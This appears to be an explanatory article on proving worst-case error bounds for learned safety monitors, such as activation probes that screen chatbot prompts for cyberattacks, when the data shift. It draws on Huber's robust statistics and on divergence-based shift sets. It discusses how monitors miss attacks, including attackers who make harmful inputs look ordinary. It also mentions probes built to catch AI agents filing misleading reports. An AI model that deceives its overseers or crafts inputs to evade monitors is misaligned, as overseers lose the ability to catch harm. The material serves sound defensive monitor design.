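# Worst-case guarantees for learned monitors under distribution shift

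## What a worst-case guarantee for a monitor says

A learned monitor is a trained model that reads the inputs, outputs or sensor data of another system and raises an alarm when it finds signs of harm. Chatbot developers use monitors to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and engineers design them to abort an aircraft's landing before a collision. Developers can measure how often a monitor errs on the data they have. But the data can change once the monitor is in use, because of new users, worse weather or a newer version of the system being monitored, and the error rate can then rise sharply even though the monitor is the same. A worst-case guarantee is a proven limit on the error that holds for every kind of data within a stated range, including the kind on which the monitor performs worst.

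Statisticians have long had limits on worst-case error. As Fauß, Zoubir and Poor recount in *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021), Peter Huber showed in 1965 that a simple test is minimax (no other test has a smaller worst-case error) when a known share of the observations are arbitrary outliers. A trained model is much harder to analyse than Huber's test, and anyone who wants a comparable limit for one must first state exactly what the limit covers.

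### Score, threshold, alarm

A monitor assigns each input a number, called the score, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a fixed threshold.

While a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Google's Gemini models. The simplest kind takes the activations at one middle layer, multiplies them by learned weights, averages the result over the prompt and converts it to a score. If the score is above a threshold, the system can run a countermeasure instead of just answering. The probe adds very little computation because the language model already computes the activations. The paper's findings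 informed the probes that now run in Gemini products.

The other machine is an aircraft approaching a runway where ground vehicles are moving, an example from *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026). The aircraft must keep a minimum distance from the vehicles. The monitor has only noisy camera readings, not the true positions, so it relies on a model of how the vehicles move and how the sensors err, learned from simulated runs. Its score is the probability, given the readings so far, that the aircraft will break the distance rule within a set number of steps. The learned model gives an interval for each transition probability, and the monitor takes the highest risk that the intervals allow.

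Both monitors can fail in two ways. The miss rate (or false negative rate) is the share of harmful cases that raise no alarm, and the false-alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of harmless cases that raise one. A higher threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but increases the miss rate, because fewer cases of either kind reach it.

Allowing slightly more false alarms can greatly reduce misses. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested probes for misleading reports by AI agents, and one of them missed 81.1% of the misleading cases at a false-alarm rate of 1% but 43.2% at a rate of 2%. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so a monitor can have an excellent AUROC and still miss four cases in five at the threshold used. The choice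 of threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, since real attacks are very rare among the prompts that users send.

The numerical examples from here on use an invented monitor that screens prompts to a chatbot. Its builders have 1,000 labelled attacks that they did not use in training. They calibrate the monitor by setting the threshold so that 50 of these attacks score below it, which gives a miss rate of 5%. The same threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 1% on a separate collection of harmless prompts. On a day with 100,000 harmless prompts and 100 attacks, the operator should expect about 1,000 false alarms, 95 caught attacks and 5 misses.

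### Three ways for the data to change

Those figures describe the nominal distribution P, from which the training and calibration data came. When the monitor is in use, its data come from some distribution Q, and there is a distribution shift whenever Q differs from P. Each input x has a correct label y. How Q differs from P matters a great deal, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) separates three cases by what changes and what stays fixed.

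In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Blurred cameras, heavier fog than the designers expected, or a software module that reads Fahrenheit values as Celsius can also cause covariate shift. A pedestrian keeps the same label in the dark, but the score may be quite different, and either error rate can rise or fall.

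A prior probability shift, or label shift, changes how common each class is but not what the examples within each class look like. For example, attacks may become more common while the attacks and harmless prompts themselves look the same as before. If the chatbot receives 1,000 attacks a day instead of 100, its monitor still misses 5% of them and still flags 1% of the harmless prompts, because each rate refers to only one class. But the share of alarms that point to a real attack rises from about 9% to about 49%, and the number of missed attacks rises from 5 a day to 50. This is a good reason to state a guarantee in terms of the two rates rather than overall accuracy, which changes with the mix of classes.

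Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and correct label. Suppose the aviation authority doubles the minimum distance to ground vehicles. An approach that was safe last week is now a violation, though every camera reading is the same, so watching the inputs would not reveal the change.

According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish a label shift from a covariate shift under the paper's assumptions. For example, if more unlabelled prompts resemble attacks this month, there may be more attackers, or there may be more security students with innocent questions. Whoever writes the guarantee has to assume one kind of shift or cover both.

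Some changes fit none of the three neatly. A company may replace the language model underneath a probe without updating the probe, which changes the activations the probe reads but not the prompts or their labels. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports 18 comparisons of this sort, using public models and thresholds set for 1% false alarms. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. After an update of one Mistral model, the miss rate rose instead, from 26.2% to 63.5%. AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, so a team that checked only AUROC would not have noticed these changes in error rates.

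### Average error and worst-case error

The chatbot monitor's 5% miss rate is an average over the 1,000 attacks that its builders happened to have. Suppose 900 of them are short messages, of which the monitor misses 3%, and 100 are hidden in long documents, of which it misses 23%. The monitor then misses 27 short messages and 23 long documents, or 50 attacks in all. If attackers start using long documents for half of their attempts, the miss rate rises to 13%, and if they use only long documents, it rises to 23%. The rate rises because the mix of attacks has changed, while the monitor gives each attack the same score it would have given on the day of the test.

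A worst-case bound replaces the average with a maximum. Write s(X) for the score of an input X, T for the threshold and 𝒰 for the shift set, which is the set of distributions that the guarantee covers. A bound b on the miss rate then means

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \Pr_{X \sim Q}\big(s(X) < T \,\big|\, X \text{ is harmful}\big) \le b .$$

If 𝒰 contains every mixture of these short and long attacks and nothing else, the smallest valid b is 23%. Gao (2026) makes the same distinction for false alarms in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. A limit on the false-alarm rate over all tasks together does not ensure the same limit within each group of tasks, so an operator who needs a limit for each group has to require it separately.

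Fauß and colleagues find that engineers' frequent objection to worst-case design, that it is too pessimistic, is justified for some types of uncertainty but not others. A detector designed for one assumed distribution is optimal for that distribution but can deteriorate quickly when the actual distribution differs, while a minimax detector performs at nearly the same level across the whole set 𝒰. The pessimism also depends on the size of 𝒰. If 𝒰 contains every possible distribution, one of them consists entirely of attacks that the monitor misses, so the only valid bound is 100%, which is vacuous (true but useless).

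### The four parts of a guarantee

A numerical bound is a worst-case guarantee only if we also specify which error it bounds, which set of distribution shifts it covers, the confidence level and the assumptions.

A guarantee needs to specify both the error and the unit over which it is counted. Hodge and colleagues recommend requirements of the form "a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%" over a request for "a robust detector", which nobody can check. If a monitor has ten occasions to raise an alarm during an agent's task, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, Gao's calculation gives a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm per harmless task, provided the occasions are independent. Users who lose their conversation to a false alarm will care about the rate per conversation. The chatbot monitor's 1% per prompt becomes 18.2% for a harmless conversation of 20 prompts if false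 alarms are independent across prompts. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere between 1% and 20%.

A shift set is similar to what safety engineers call an operational design domain, the list of conditions (rainfall, wind speed, type of road) under which a system's safety claims apply. Hodge and colleagues write that nobody can assume the guarantees hold outside this domain. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. Chinese signs are outside its domain, but the detector may also fail on a rare European sign inside the domain, because it may have been trained on too few images of that sign to learn it. An error rate depends on how often each condition occurs, which the domain doesn't specify. A shift set therefore has to consist of distributions, usually all those within a fixed distance of P, called the radius.

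The guarantee needs a confidence level because the calibration data are only a sample. Another 1,000 attacks from the same source could easily give 43 or 57 misses at this threshold. Gao sets out the standard calculation for false alarms, which also works for misses if the order of the scores is reversed. If the threshold is the 51st lowest of the 1,000 attack scores, the true miss rate under P exceeds 6.3% in at most 5% of all possible calibration samples. The builders can therefore claim a miss rate of at most 6.3% with 95% confidence, while the 5% they observed is only their best estimate. A sample can also be too small to support any claim. Certifying a false-alarm rate of 5% with the same confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. One of Gao's experiments had 23, so the procedure set no threshold.

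"95% confidence" covers only the risk of drawing an unrepresentative calibration sample. Gao's bound holds only if the calibration and deployment data come from the same distribution. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data.

Readers most easily overlook a guarantee's assumptions, because the numbers don't include them. Skurka and colleagues prove that their monitor converges to the ideal one as the simulated data grow, provided that the learned model has the same set of states as the real system. They then withheld some of the system's variables from the learner, which broke that condition. In one of these trials, on a toy model of snakes and ladders, the monitor missed more than the ideal one at some thresholds. In the others it was still cautious, though the proof no longer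 guaranteed this.

### A claim with a part missing

Workado, a US company, sold a detector of AI-generated text and claimed it was over 98% accurate "across all types of text" from generative AI programs. According to *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), a notice by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, the model behind the detector had learned to classify only academic writing accurately. Customers submitted marketing copy, but the detector was only around 53% accurate in tests on non-academic AI-generated text.

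Workado's accuracy claim lacked a supported shift set. The figure may well have been right for academic prose, but the company claimed it for all types of text, and the FTC alleged that it had no competent evidence for that range. "Accuracy" is also a poor measure because it merges the two error rates. On a collection in which 98% of the texts are by humans, a program that always answers "human" is 98% accurate but misses every AI-generated text. The 53% figure has the same problem. In the notice, it refers to AI-generated text, which would mean a miss rate of about 47%, but in an FTC press release it refers to general-purpose content, and neither error rate can be recovered from that. The FTC has since approved a final order that forbids Workado from making claims about the detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence.

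The builders of the chatbot monitor can state a better guarantee using the data they already have. With 95% confidence over the draw of the 1,000 calibration attacks, at most 6.3% of single-prompt attacks from the nominal distribution P raise no alarm. This bound applies only to P, and it assumes that the calibration attacks are independent draws from P with correct labels and that the language model and the threshold do not change. The statement includes all four parts of a guarantee. It also makes the weakness clear, since the shift set contains only P and attackers have no reason to limit themselves to attacks from P.

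Enlarging the set of shifts that a guarantee covers, without overstating the guarantee, takes several steps in order. Classical robust statistics comes first, because it shows how small a worst-case error can be when part of the data is arbitrary. The monitor's builders then choose which shifts to cover, and every later number depends on that choice. They train the monitor for the worst of those shifts, set the threshold with a margin for them, and compute a bound on the finished model's error. For inputs outside any set they can defend, they need a rule under which the monitor withholds its verdict and passes the case to another check. Once the monitor is running, somebody has to watch for signs that the data have left the set, and test the monitor on shifts its builders did not choose.

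## The standard to meet: minimax estimation and detection with corrupted data

Robust statistics began with a much simpler task than monitoring, which was to estimate one quantity accurately from many measurements when a few of them may be wrong by any amount. Peter Huber found the best estimator for this task in 1964. Donoho and Montanari write in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) that his paper showed that robust statistics was open to mathematical analysis. A year later he solved the corresponding problem for detectors. In both cases he derived the smallest worst-case error achievable under stated conditions, so his results are a natural standard for a learned monitor's guarantee.

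### Estimating a distance from faulty readings

Suppose a sensor on the landing aircraft measures the distance to a parked vehicle n times. Each reading equals the true distance plus a random error. If we take the sensor's usual error (its standard deviation) as the unit of length, the errors of a healthy sensor follow the standard normal distribution, written Φ. Huber's model adds contamination: each error comes from Φ with probability 1−ε and from some other distribution H with probability ε. The errors as a whole then have the distribution

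$$F = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi + \varepsilon H .$$

H is arbitrary. It could describe reflections, a software fault or an attacker with a laser. The analyst knows an upper limit on ε but doesn't know H or which readings are bad.

The obvious estimate is the average of the readings. For large n, the variance of an estimator is about V/n, where V depends on the estimator and on F. The average has V = 1 on clean data. If 5% of the errors come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, V is 0.95 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, and if that standard deviation is 100, V is about 501. Since H can be as wide as we like, V has no upper limit, so the average has no worst-case guarantee for any ε above zero.

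The lecture notes *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) give three reasons to use a robust estimator rather than delete the outliers first. Outliers can be hard to recognise without a robust estimate to compare them with, several of them can hide one another, and mistaken deletions distort the remaining data.

Huber kept every reading but limited its influence. For any trial value θ of the distance, the residual of a reading x is x − θ. The average is the value of θ at which the residuals add up to zero. Huber's estimator is the value at which the clipped residuals add up to zero:

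$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi(x_i-\theta)=0, \qquad \psi(r)=\max(-k,\min(k,r)).$$

A reading 1,000 units too high counts as only k units too high. A very large k clips nothing, so the estimator is the average. As k approaches zero, only the sign of each residual matters, and the estimator becomes the median.

For estimators of this form, V is the mean of ψ² divided by the square of the mean slope of ψ. The slope is 1 for residuals within ±k and 0 outside, so a bad reading does most damage outside ±k, where it adds the largest possible amount, k², to the numerator and nothing to the denominator. If all the contamination lies there, then

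$$V=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_\Phi[\psi^2]+\varepsilon k^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^2\,(2\Phi(k)-1)^2},$$

where Φ(k) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below k. A small k limits the pull of bad readings but discards information from good ones, and a large k does the opposite. The best compromise solves

$$\frac{2\varphi(k)}{k}-2\Phi(-k)=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where φ is the standard normal density. At this k the worst-case V simplifies to 1/[(1−ε)(2Φ(k)−1)].

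For ε = 5%, the right-hand side is 0.0526 and the solution is k ≈ 1.40, where the left-hand side is 0.0524. The estimator then leaves about 84% of the clean residuals unclipped, and the worst-case V is 1/(0.95 × 0.838), about 1.26. With 1,000 readings, the standard error is at most 0.035 for any symmetric H, compared with 0.032 for the average of 1,000 clean readings.

### The least favourable distribution

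Huber treated the problem as a game, which helps show why no other choice of ψ has a smaller worst case. The statistician chooses the estimator to minimize V, and an imaginary opponent called nature chooses H to maximize it.

Nature's best move depends on Fisher information, written I(F), which measures how much one reading from F reveals about the true distance. An estimator that is unbiased in large samples can't have V below 1/I(F). Nature should therefore choose the contaminated distribution with the least Fisher information. This least favourable distribution has the density

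$$f_0(x)=\begin{cases}(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(x) & |x|\le k,\\ (1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(k)\,e^{-k(|x|-k)} & |x|>k.\end{cases}$$

It is a scaled normal curve in the middle with exponential tails. The equation for k comes from requiring the total probability under this curve to be 1.

If the errors follow f₀, the most precise estimator is the maximum-likelihood estimator for f₀. The slope of −log f₀ equals x in the middle and ±k in the tails, so that estimator is Huber's. If the statistician has already chosen Huber's estimator, no symmetric H makes it less precise than the one in f₀ does, because f₀ has all its contamination outside ±k. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, which makes 1.26 the value of the game at ε = 5%. *Short course on robust statistics* proves the same result for other symmetric nominal distributions with log-concave densities.

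The formulas in *Short course on robust statistics* give the following values for ε = 5%. The bias in the last column is the distance between the truth and the value the estimator approaches as n grows.

| Estimator | V on clean data | Worst V, symmetric H | Worst bias, any H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | unbounded | unbounded |
| Huber's, k = 1.40 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 0.09 |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.74 | 0.07 |

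### Errors on one side

Huber's variance result assumes that H is symmetric, so bad readings are as likely to be too long as too short. Real faults often push readings in one direction. The estimate then has a bias that more data can't remove.

Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, simulated this case with every bad reading four standard deviations too high. They computed the usual 95% confidence intervals around Huber's estimate, with k = 1.345. With 200 readings, the intervals contained the true value 82% of the time at ε = 5% and 39% of the time at ε = 10%. With 20 readings at ε = 10%, they contained it 91% of the time. The larger samples did worse because the intervals narrowed while the bias stayed the same.

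A valid interval has to allow for the worst bias as well as the variance. Fraiman and colleagues derived the shortest intervals that do this for any H. At ε = 5%, their 95% interval extends 0.265 to either side of the estimate with 100 readings and 0.157 with 500, a reduction of 41%. The ordinary interval for clean data extends 0.196 and 0.088, a reduction of 55%. The best k also falls as n grows, which brings the estimator closer to the median.

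The median has the smallest worst-case bias of any estimator that shifts along with the data. At ε = 5% this bias is 0.066. It can't be lower, because contamination can hide the difference between two true distances that are 0.132 apart. The normal distributions around them have a total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give any one event) of 0.0526. Since this is no more than ε/(1−ε), contamination can make the two distributions identical. An estimator then has the same data to work with in both cases and must be wrong by at least 0.066 in one of them.

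### Many unknowns at once

A learned monitor has many parameters, and Huber's 1.26 applies to a single one. Donoho and Montanari studied linear regression with p unknown coefficients and n observations, where p grows in proportion to n and the noise is contaminated. They proved that the best tuning of Huber's estimator has a worst-case variance per coefficient of

$$\frac{1}{I(F_0)-p/n},$$

where F₀ is the least favourable distribution. I(F₀) is about 0.796 at ε = 5%. With ten observations per coefficient the worst-case variance is 1.44, and with two it is 3.38. With two observations per coefficient it becomes infinite once ε reaches about 19%, although the estimator of a single distance has a finite worst case at every ε below 100%. The result covers only n greater than p. A probe with 5,000 weights trained on 1,000 examples is well outside that range.

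Other estimators can do better in high dimensions. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, derived the smallest worst-case error for a wide range of problems, up to a constant factor. It has two parts: the error that the problem would have without contamination, and ε². For the mean of a p-dimensional normal distribution with unit variances, the worst-case squared error is of the order

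$$\max\!\left(\frac{p}{n},\ \varepsilon^2\right).$$

With p = 100 and ε = 5%, the two terms are equal at n = 40,000, and samples beyond that can't improve the order of the error. The ε² term, like the 0.066 above, arises because contamination can make two means that differ by about ε impossible to tell apart using the data.

The rate is hard to reach because its ε² term doesn't depend on p. Taking the median coordinate by coordinate doesn't reach it, since a bias of 0.066 in each of 100 coordinates adds up to a squared error of 0.44. Chen and colleagues' estimator compares candidate distributions in pairs and selects the one that wins most often. The number of candidates it needs grows exponentially with p, so the method is mainly of theoretical use. Researchers have since designed neural-network estimators that reach the same rate in theory.

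### The clipped likelihood ratio

A detector has to decide between two hypotheses, that the state is harmless or that it is harmful. Readings have distribution P₀ in the harmless state and P₁ in the harmful state, with densities p₀ and p₁. The likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) is how many times more likely a reading x is in the harmful state than in the harmless one. If P₀ and P₁ are known exactly and the readings are independent, the best test multiplies these ratios over all readings and raises an alarm when the product reaches a threshold.

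One bad reading can ruin this test. Suppose P₀ is normal with mean 0 and P₁ is normal with mean 1, both with standard deviation 1. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a reading x is then x − 0.5, and adding these logarithms multiplies the ratios. The state is harmful, and nine sensors report 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8. Their logarithms add up to 4.5, a likelihood ratio of about 90 to 1 in favour of harm. A tenth sensor is broken and reports −20. The logarithm for that reading is −20.5, which brings the total to −16, or about 9 million to 1 in favour of no harm.

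*A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) solved this by clipping each factor to a fixed range. For these two distributions and ε = 5% in both states, the optimal limits are 0.39 and 2.59, so each logarithm stays between −0.95 and 0.95. Clipping slightly lowers the logarithms for the two highest good readings, and the nine good readings now contribute a total of 4.1. The broken sensor subtracts 0.95, which leaves 3.15, or about 23 to 1 in favour of harm. With a threshold of 10 to 1, the test would catch the harm only with clipping.

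According to *Robust inference* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, among all tests that keep the false-alarm rate within a fixed limit for every distribution near P₀, the clipped test has the smallest worst-case miss rate over the distributions near P₁.

Fauß and colleagues point out that the least favourable outliers lie in the same range as clean data and resemble readings from the other state, unlike a value of −20. In the example, the worst outliers for the clipped test in the harmful state are readings below −0.45, which are common when nothing is wrong. A monitor's builders should therefore worry more about harmful inputs that look ordinary than about bizarre ones.

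### Where no test beats guessing

Nature can use contamination to make the two states produce identical data distributions when the total variation distance between P₀ and P₁ is at most ε/(1−ε). To do this, it must add probability to (1−ε)P₀ wherever (1−ε)P₁ is larger, and to (1−ε)P₁ wherever (1−ε)P₀ is larger. Each distribution needs a total addition of (1−ε) times the total variation distance, and nature can add only ε to each.

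The two normal distributions in the sensor example have a total variation distance of 0.383, so they become indistinguishable at ε = 27.7%. Beyond that point, more readings don't help, because the data can have the same distribution in both states. Fauß and colleagues find a similar limit, about 28%, for a pair of normal distributions that differ in spread as well as in mean. They compare this limit with the breakdown point of an estimator, the share of bad data at which its error can become arbitrarily large. The breakdown point is 0 for the average and 50% for the median, so a statistician can raise it by choosing a better estimator. The detection limit depends on P₀ and P₁, and a better test can't raise it. To raise it, the builders would need measurements on which the two states differ more.

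Huber's test also requires ε, because the clipping limits depend on it. Chen and colleagues note that nobody can estimate ε from the data if H is unspecified, and they analyse a simpler test that doesn't use ε. The test takes the set A of readings that are more likely under P₀ than under P₁ and checks whether the share of observed readings in A is closer to the probability of A under P₀ or under P₁. In the sensor example, A contains all readings below 0.5, and the test raises an alarm if more than half of the readings are above 0.5. Seven of the ten are, so it raises an alarm.

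For n independent readings, and if the total variation distance TV exceeds 2ε, the worst-case miss rate and the worst-case false-alarm rate of this test add up to at most

$$4\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,(\mathrm{TV}-2\varepsilon)^2\right).$$

At ε = 5%, this bound is 0.13% with 200 readings in the sensor example. With ten readings it is 2.7, which is vacuous. The operator can run the test without knowing ε but needs an upper limit on ε to claim the bound.

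### When one worst case serves every threshold

A single pair of least favourable distributions is the worst case for the clipped test at every threshold and every number of readings, so designers can change the threshold or add sensors without solving the problem again. In 1973, Huber and Volker Strassen identified the sets of distributions for which such a pair exists.

Their condition concerns the upper probability v(A), which is the largest probability that any distribution in the set gives to an event A. Under mild technical assumptions, the pair exists if, for all events A and B,

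$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\le v(A)+v(B).$$

Mathematicians call such a v a 2-alternating capacity. Contamination satisfies the condition, since v(A) is (1−ε)P(A) + ε for every nonempty event A. Fauß and colleagues describe the condition as sufficient and, in a certain sense, necessary. They also give an equivalent description of the pair as the two members, one from each set, that are most similar to each other under every similarity measure in a large family.

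Many natural sets fail the condition. One example is the Kullback–Leibler ball, which contains every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from P is below a fixed radius. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. For such balls, the worst pair changes with the threshold and with the number of readings. Gül (2026), in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, notes that no deterministic minimax test exists for them even with a single reading. A minimax test exists if it may decide some cases at random, but the random part doesn't carry over to tests that multiply the ratios of several readings. Fauß and colleagues add that a minimax test for several readings may still exist, but its worst case would be much harder to find.

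A weaker guarantee is available for these sets. A test is asymptotically minimax if its worst-case error falls at the fastest possible rate as the number of readings grows, which promises nothing definite for ten readings. Gül's paper connects the weaker guarantee to the stronger one. To find the asymptotic test, one solves

$$\min_{0<u<1}\ \max_{G_0,\,G_1}\int g_1^{\,u}\,g_0^{\,1-u},$$

where G₀ and G₁ range over the two sets and g₀ and g₁ are their densities. The integral is 1 if the two densities are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Gül proves that whenever a minimax test exists for finite samples, it is the same as the asymptotic one, provided that the maximum has a unique solution. Designers can therefore obtain exact tests from one optimisation problem, where earlier authors had to guess the form of the answer and then verify it.

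The same paper extends Huber's test for total variation sets to unequal radii. Huber's derivation used the same radius for both states, which suits a radio receiver with one source of noise. The extension lets the builders of a chatbot monitor give the harmful state a larger radius if they are fairly sure what harmless traffic looks like but much less sure about next month's attacks. The theorem doesn't extend to Kullback–Leibler balls, because no finite-sample test exists for them.

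### The charge of pessimism

Huber's estimator loses little accuracy on clean data, so the objection that worst-case design is too pessimistic hardly applies to it. At ε = 5%, its variance on clean data is about 5% higher than that of the average, but its worst-case variance is 1.26, while the average's is unbounded.

The objection is stronger when the shift set is too large. As ε approaches the point where the two states overlap, the least favourable distributions become nearly identical and the test gets closer to random guessing, even on clean data. Fauß and colleagues call this over-robustification. In one of their examples, a test that ignores weak evidence gives many samples a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and its false-alarm rate is about 12.5% or 50.7%, depending only on how it treats these ties. They describe such a jump as a warning sign, and a designer who sees it has probably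 chosen too large a set.

Fauß and colleagues acknowledge that if the noise level is the only unknown and can be estimated reliably, a detector that adapts to the estimate will usually do better than a minimax detector. A minimax detector makes more sense when conditions change too quickly to estimate or when the whole shape of the distribution is uncertain. The shape is often uncertain for language model monitors, since nobody has a short list of parameters that describes all future attacks.

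The likelihood of a near-worst case also matters. In detection, the least favourable outliers look like ordinary readings from the wrong state. A faulty sensor that fluctuates around a slightly wrong value can produce them, and an attacker who wants to pass for a harmless user has a reason to produce them deliberately. For monitors, this is the best reply to the objection, but it supports planning for the worst case only if the set of corruptions considered is realistic in size.

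The contamination model can also be too optimistic. It allows a few observations to be completely wrong but assumes that all the others follow P exactly. In practice, every observation may be slightly off, as when fog dims each image a little, and modeling such changes requires other shift sets.

### What the classical guarantee rests on

Huber's results require a known nominal model. The clipping limits for the sensors come from the exact densities p₀ and p₁, and the value k = 1.40 assumes normal errors with a known standard deviation. But nobody can write down the density of harmful prompts. The builders of the chatbot monitor could instead apply the theory to its scores, because if a share ε of the prompts is contaminated, at most a share ε of the scores is. They would still have to estimate the scores' two densities from samples, and the estimation error would be in addition to ε. The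 score also discards information, so a test based on scores can't outperform the best test based on the prompts.

The contaminated share needs an upper limit, which must come from knowledge of the data's source. For a sensor, maintenance records may show how often the hardware fails. Attackers have no comparable failure rate, and if one new technique works, all of them may adopt it. The limit also has to apply to each state separately. On the day with 100,000 harmless prompts and 100 attacks, replacing every attack with something new would contaminate only 0.1% of the traffic but 100% of the harmful state. No bound on the miss rate could then hold, even though an operator who measured contamination over all traffic would consider 0.1% negligible.

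Finally, the very low error rates of classical detection come from pooling many observations of one state. In the sensor example, the test that compares readings with 0.5 has a worst-case error rate of 34% in each state when it sees one reading, and the rates fall exponentially as readings are added. The readings must all concern the same state, but they don't have to be fully independent. According to Fauß and colleagues, it is enough that each reading's distribution, given the earlier ones, stays within the set.

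Huber wanted to prevent a small minority of observations from ever overriding the majority, though he noted that the minority might still be a valuable source of information for improving the model. In monitoring, the operator may need to catch that minority. A user might ask for help with an attack once in a conversation of 20 prompts. If a pooled test treats the conversation as 20 observations of a harmful state, 95% of them are contaminated. Clipping makes this worse. If each observation contributes a factor of at most 2.59, the test needs at least five suspicious observations to reach a threshold of 99 to 1, so a single blatant request can't raise an alarm.

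A monitor that judges each prompt separately avoids this problem but loses the benefit of pooling. If its miss rate under P is e and a share ε of the attacks is replaced arbitrarily, its worst-case miss rate is (1−ε)e + ε. The chatbot monitor misses 5% of attacks under P, so at ε = 5% its miss rate could reach 9.75%, however many prompts it has already screened.

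## Choosing the shifts the guarantee must cover

Huber's contamination model poorly describes fog, which affects every camera image, and attackers who start to prefer long documents to short messages without inventing new attacks. A bound that covers one kind of change can be worthless against another, so builders have to decide what kind of change they expect before they decide how large it may be.

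### Total variation balls

The total variation ball of radius ρ around P contains every distribution Q that gives each event a probability within ρ of its probability under P. In *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) equivalently describe it as the set of distributions an adversary can produce by moving up to a share ρ of the probability anywhere. The adversary can therefore replace only a limited share of the inputs, but the replacements can be arbitrarily strange.

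The simplest worst-case bound follows at once. Let P and Q be distributions of attacks, and let A be the event that an attack scores below the threshold. Its probability under P is the miss rate e, so

$$Q(A)\le P(A)+\rho = e+\rho .$$

The chatbot monitor has e = 5%, so at ρ = 5% its miss rate is at most 10%. This bound holds for any monitor, including a black box. No tighter bound is possible if we know only e, because the adversary can replace 5% of the attacks, all of them ones that the monitor catches, with attacks that it misses. Contamination gave a slightly lower bound of 9.75% because it replaces attacks at random, including some that the monitor already missed.

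### Bounded density ratios

Another set limits how much more common anything can become. It contains every Q whose density q satisfies q(x) ≤ B·p(x) for all x, which means that no event becomes more than B times as likely. Adding up this inequality over the missed attacks gives

$$Q(A)\le B\cdot P(A)=B\,e .$$

With B = 2, the chatbot monitor again misses at most 10%. To claim a bound with 95% confidence, its builders should replace the observed 5% with its upper limit of 6.3%, which raises the bound to 11.3% for the total variation ball and 12.6% for the density ratio.

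The two bounds differ greatly for a better monitor. If e were 0.1%, doubling it would give 0.2%, while adding 5 percentage points would give 5.1%. A total variation bound is never below ρ, however good the monitor is.

The drawback of the ratio bound is that it excludes new attacks, since an attack with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. The set therefore suits changes in the mix of known attacks, and it covers a complete switch to any group that makes up at least 1/B of the attacks under P.

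### Hellinger and other f-divergence balls

An f-divergence limits the density ratio on average, so the ratio may be large for a few inputs. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, define it as

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\int f\!\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right)p(x)\,dx ,$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(t) = ½(t−1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. According to *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016), a quadratic penalty makes it hard for an adversary to concentrate on a few categories of data, while the Kullback–Leibler penalty makes it easier. Builders who fear that one rare kind of attack will suddenly become popular have a reason to prefer Kullback–Leibler.

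Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance,

$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\int\left(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2dx},$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A Hellinger ball contains every Q with H(P,Q) ≤ h. It asks little of the monitor, since the resulting error bound needs only a loss with an upper limit.

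Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, object that f-divergence balls exclude data with zero probability under P. This is true of the Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences, which become infinite if any such data appear, but not of the Hellinger distance, which stays finite. If a share ε of the attacks is entirely new and the others keep their proportions, the Hellinger distance is √(1−√(1−ε)), or 0.16 for ε = 5%.

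To see how much the choice of set matters, suppose that long documents rise from 10% of attacks to 50%, as in the earlier example, and nothing else changes. The true miss rate is then 13%. For each set, the table gives the smallest radius that includes this shift and the highest miss rate that a monitor with e = 5% could have anywhere in the set.

| Shift set | Radius needed | Highest miss rate |
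|---|---|---|
| Changes in length only | up to 50% long documents | 13% |
| Density ratio | B = 5 | 25% |
| Chi-squared ball | 0.89 | 34% |
| Kullback–Leibler ball | 0.51 | 38% |
| Hellinger ball | h = 0.32 | 40% |
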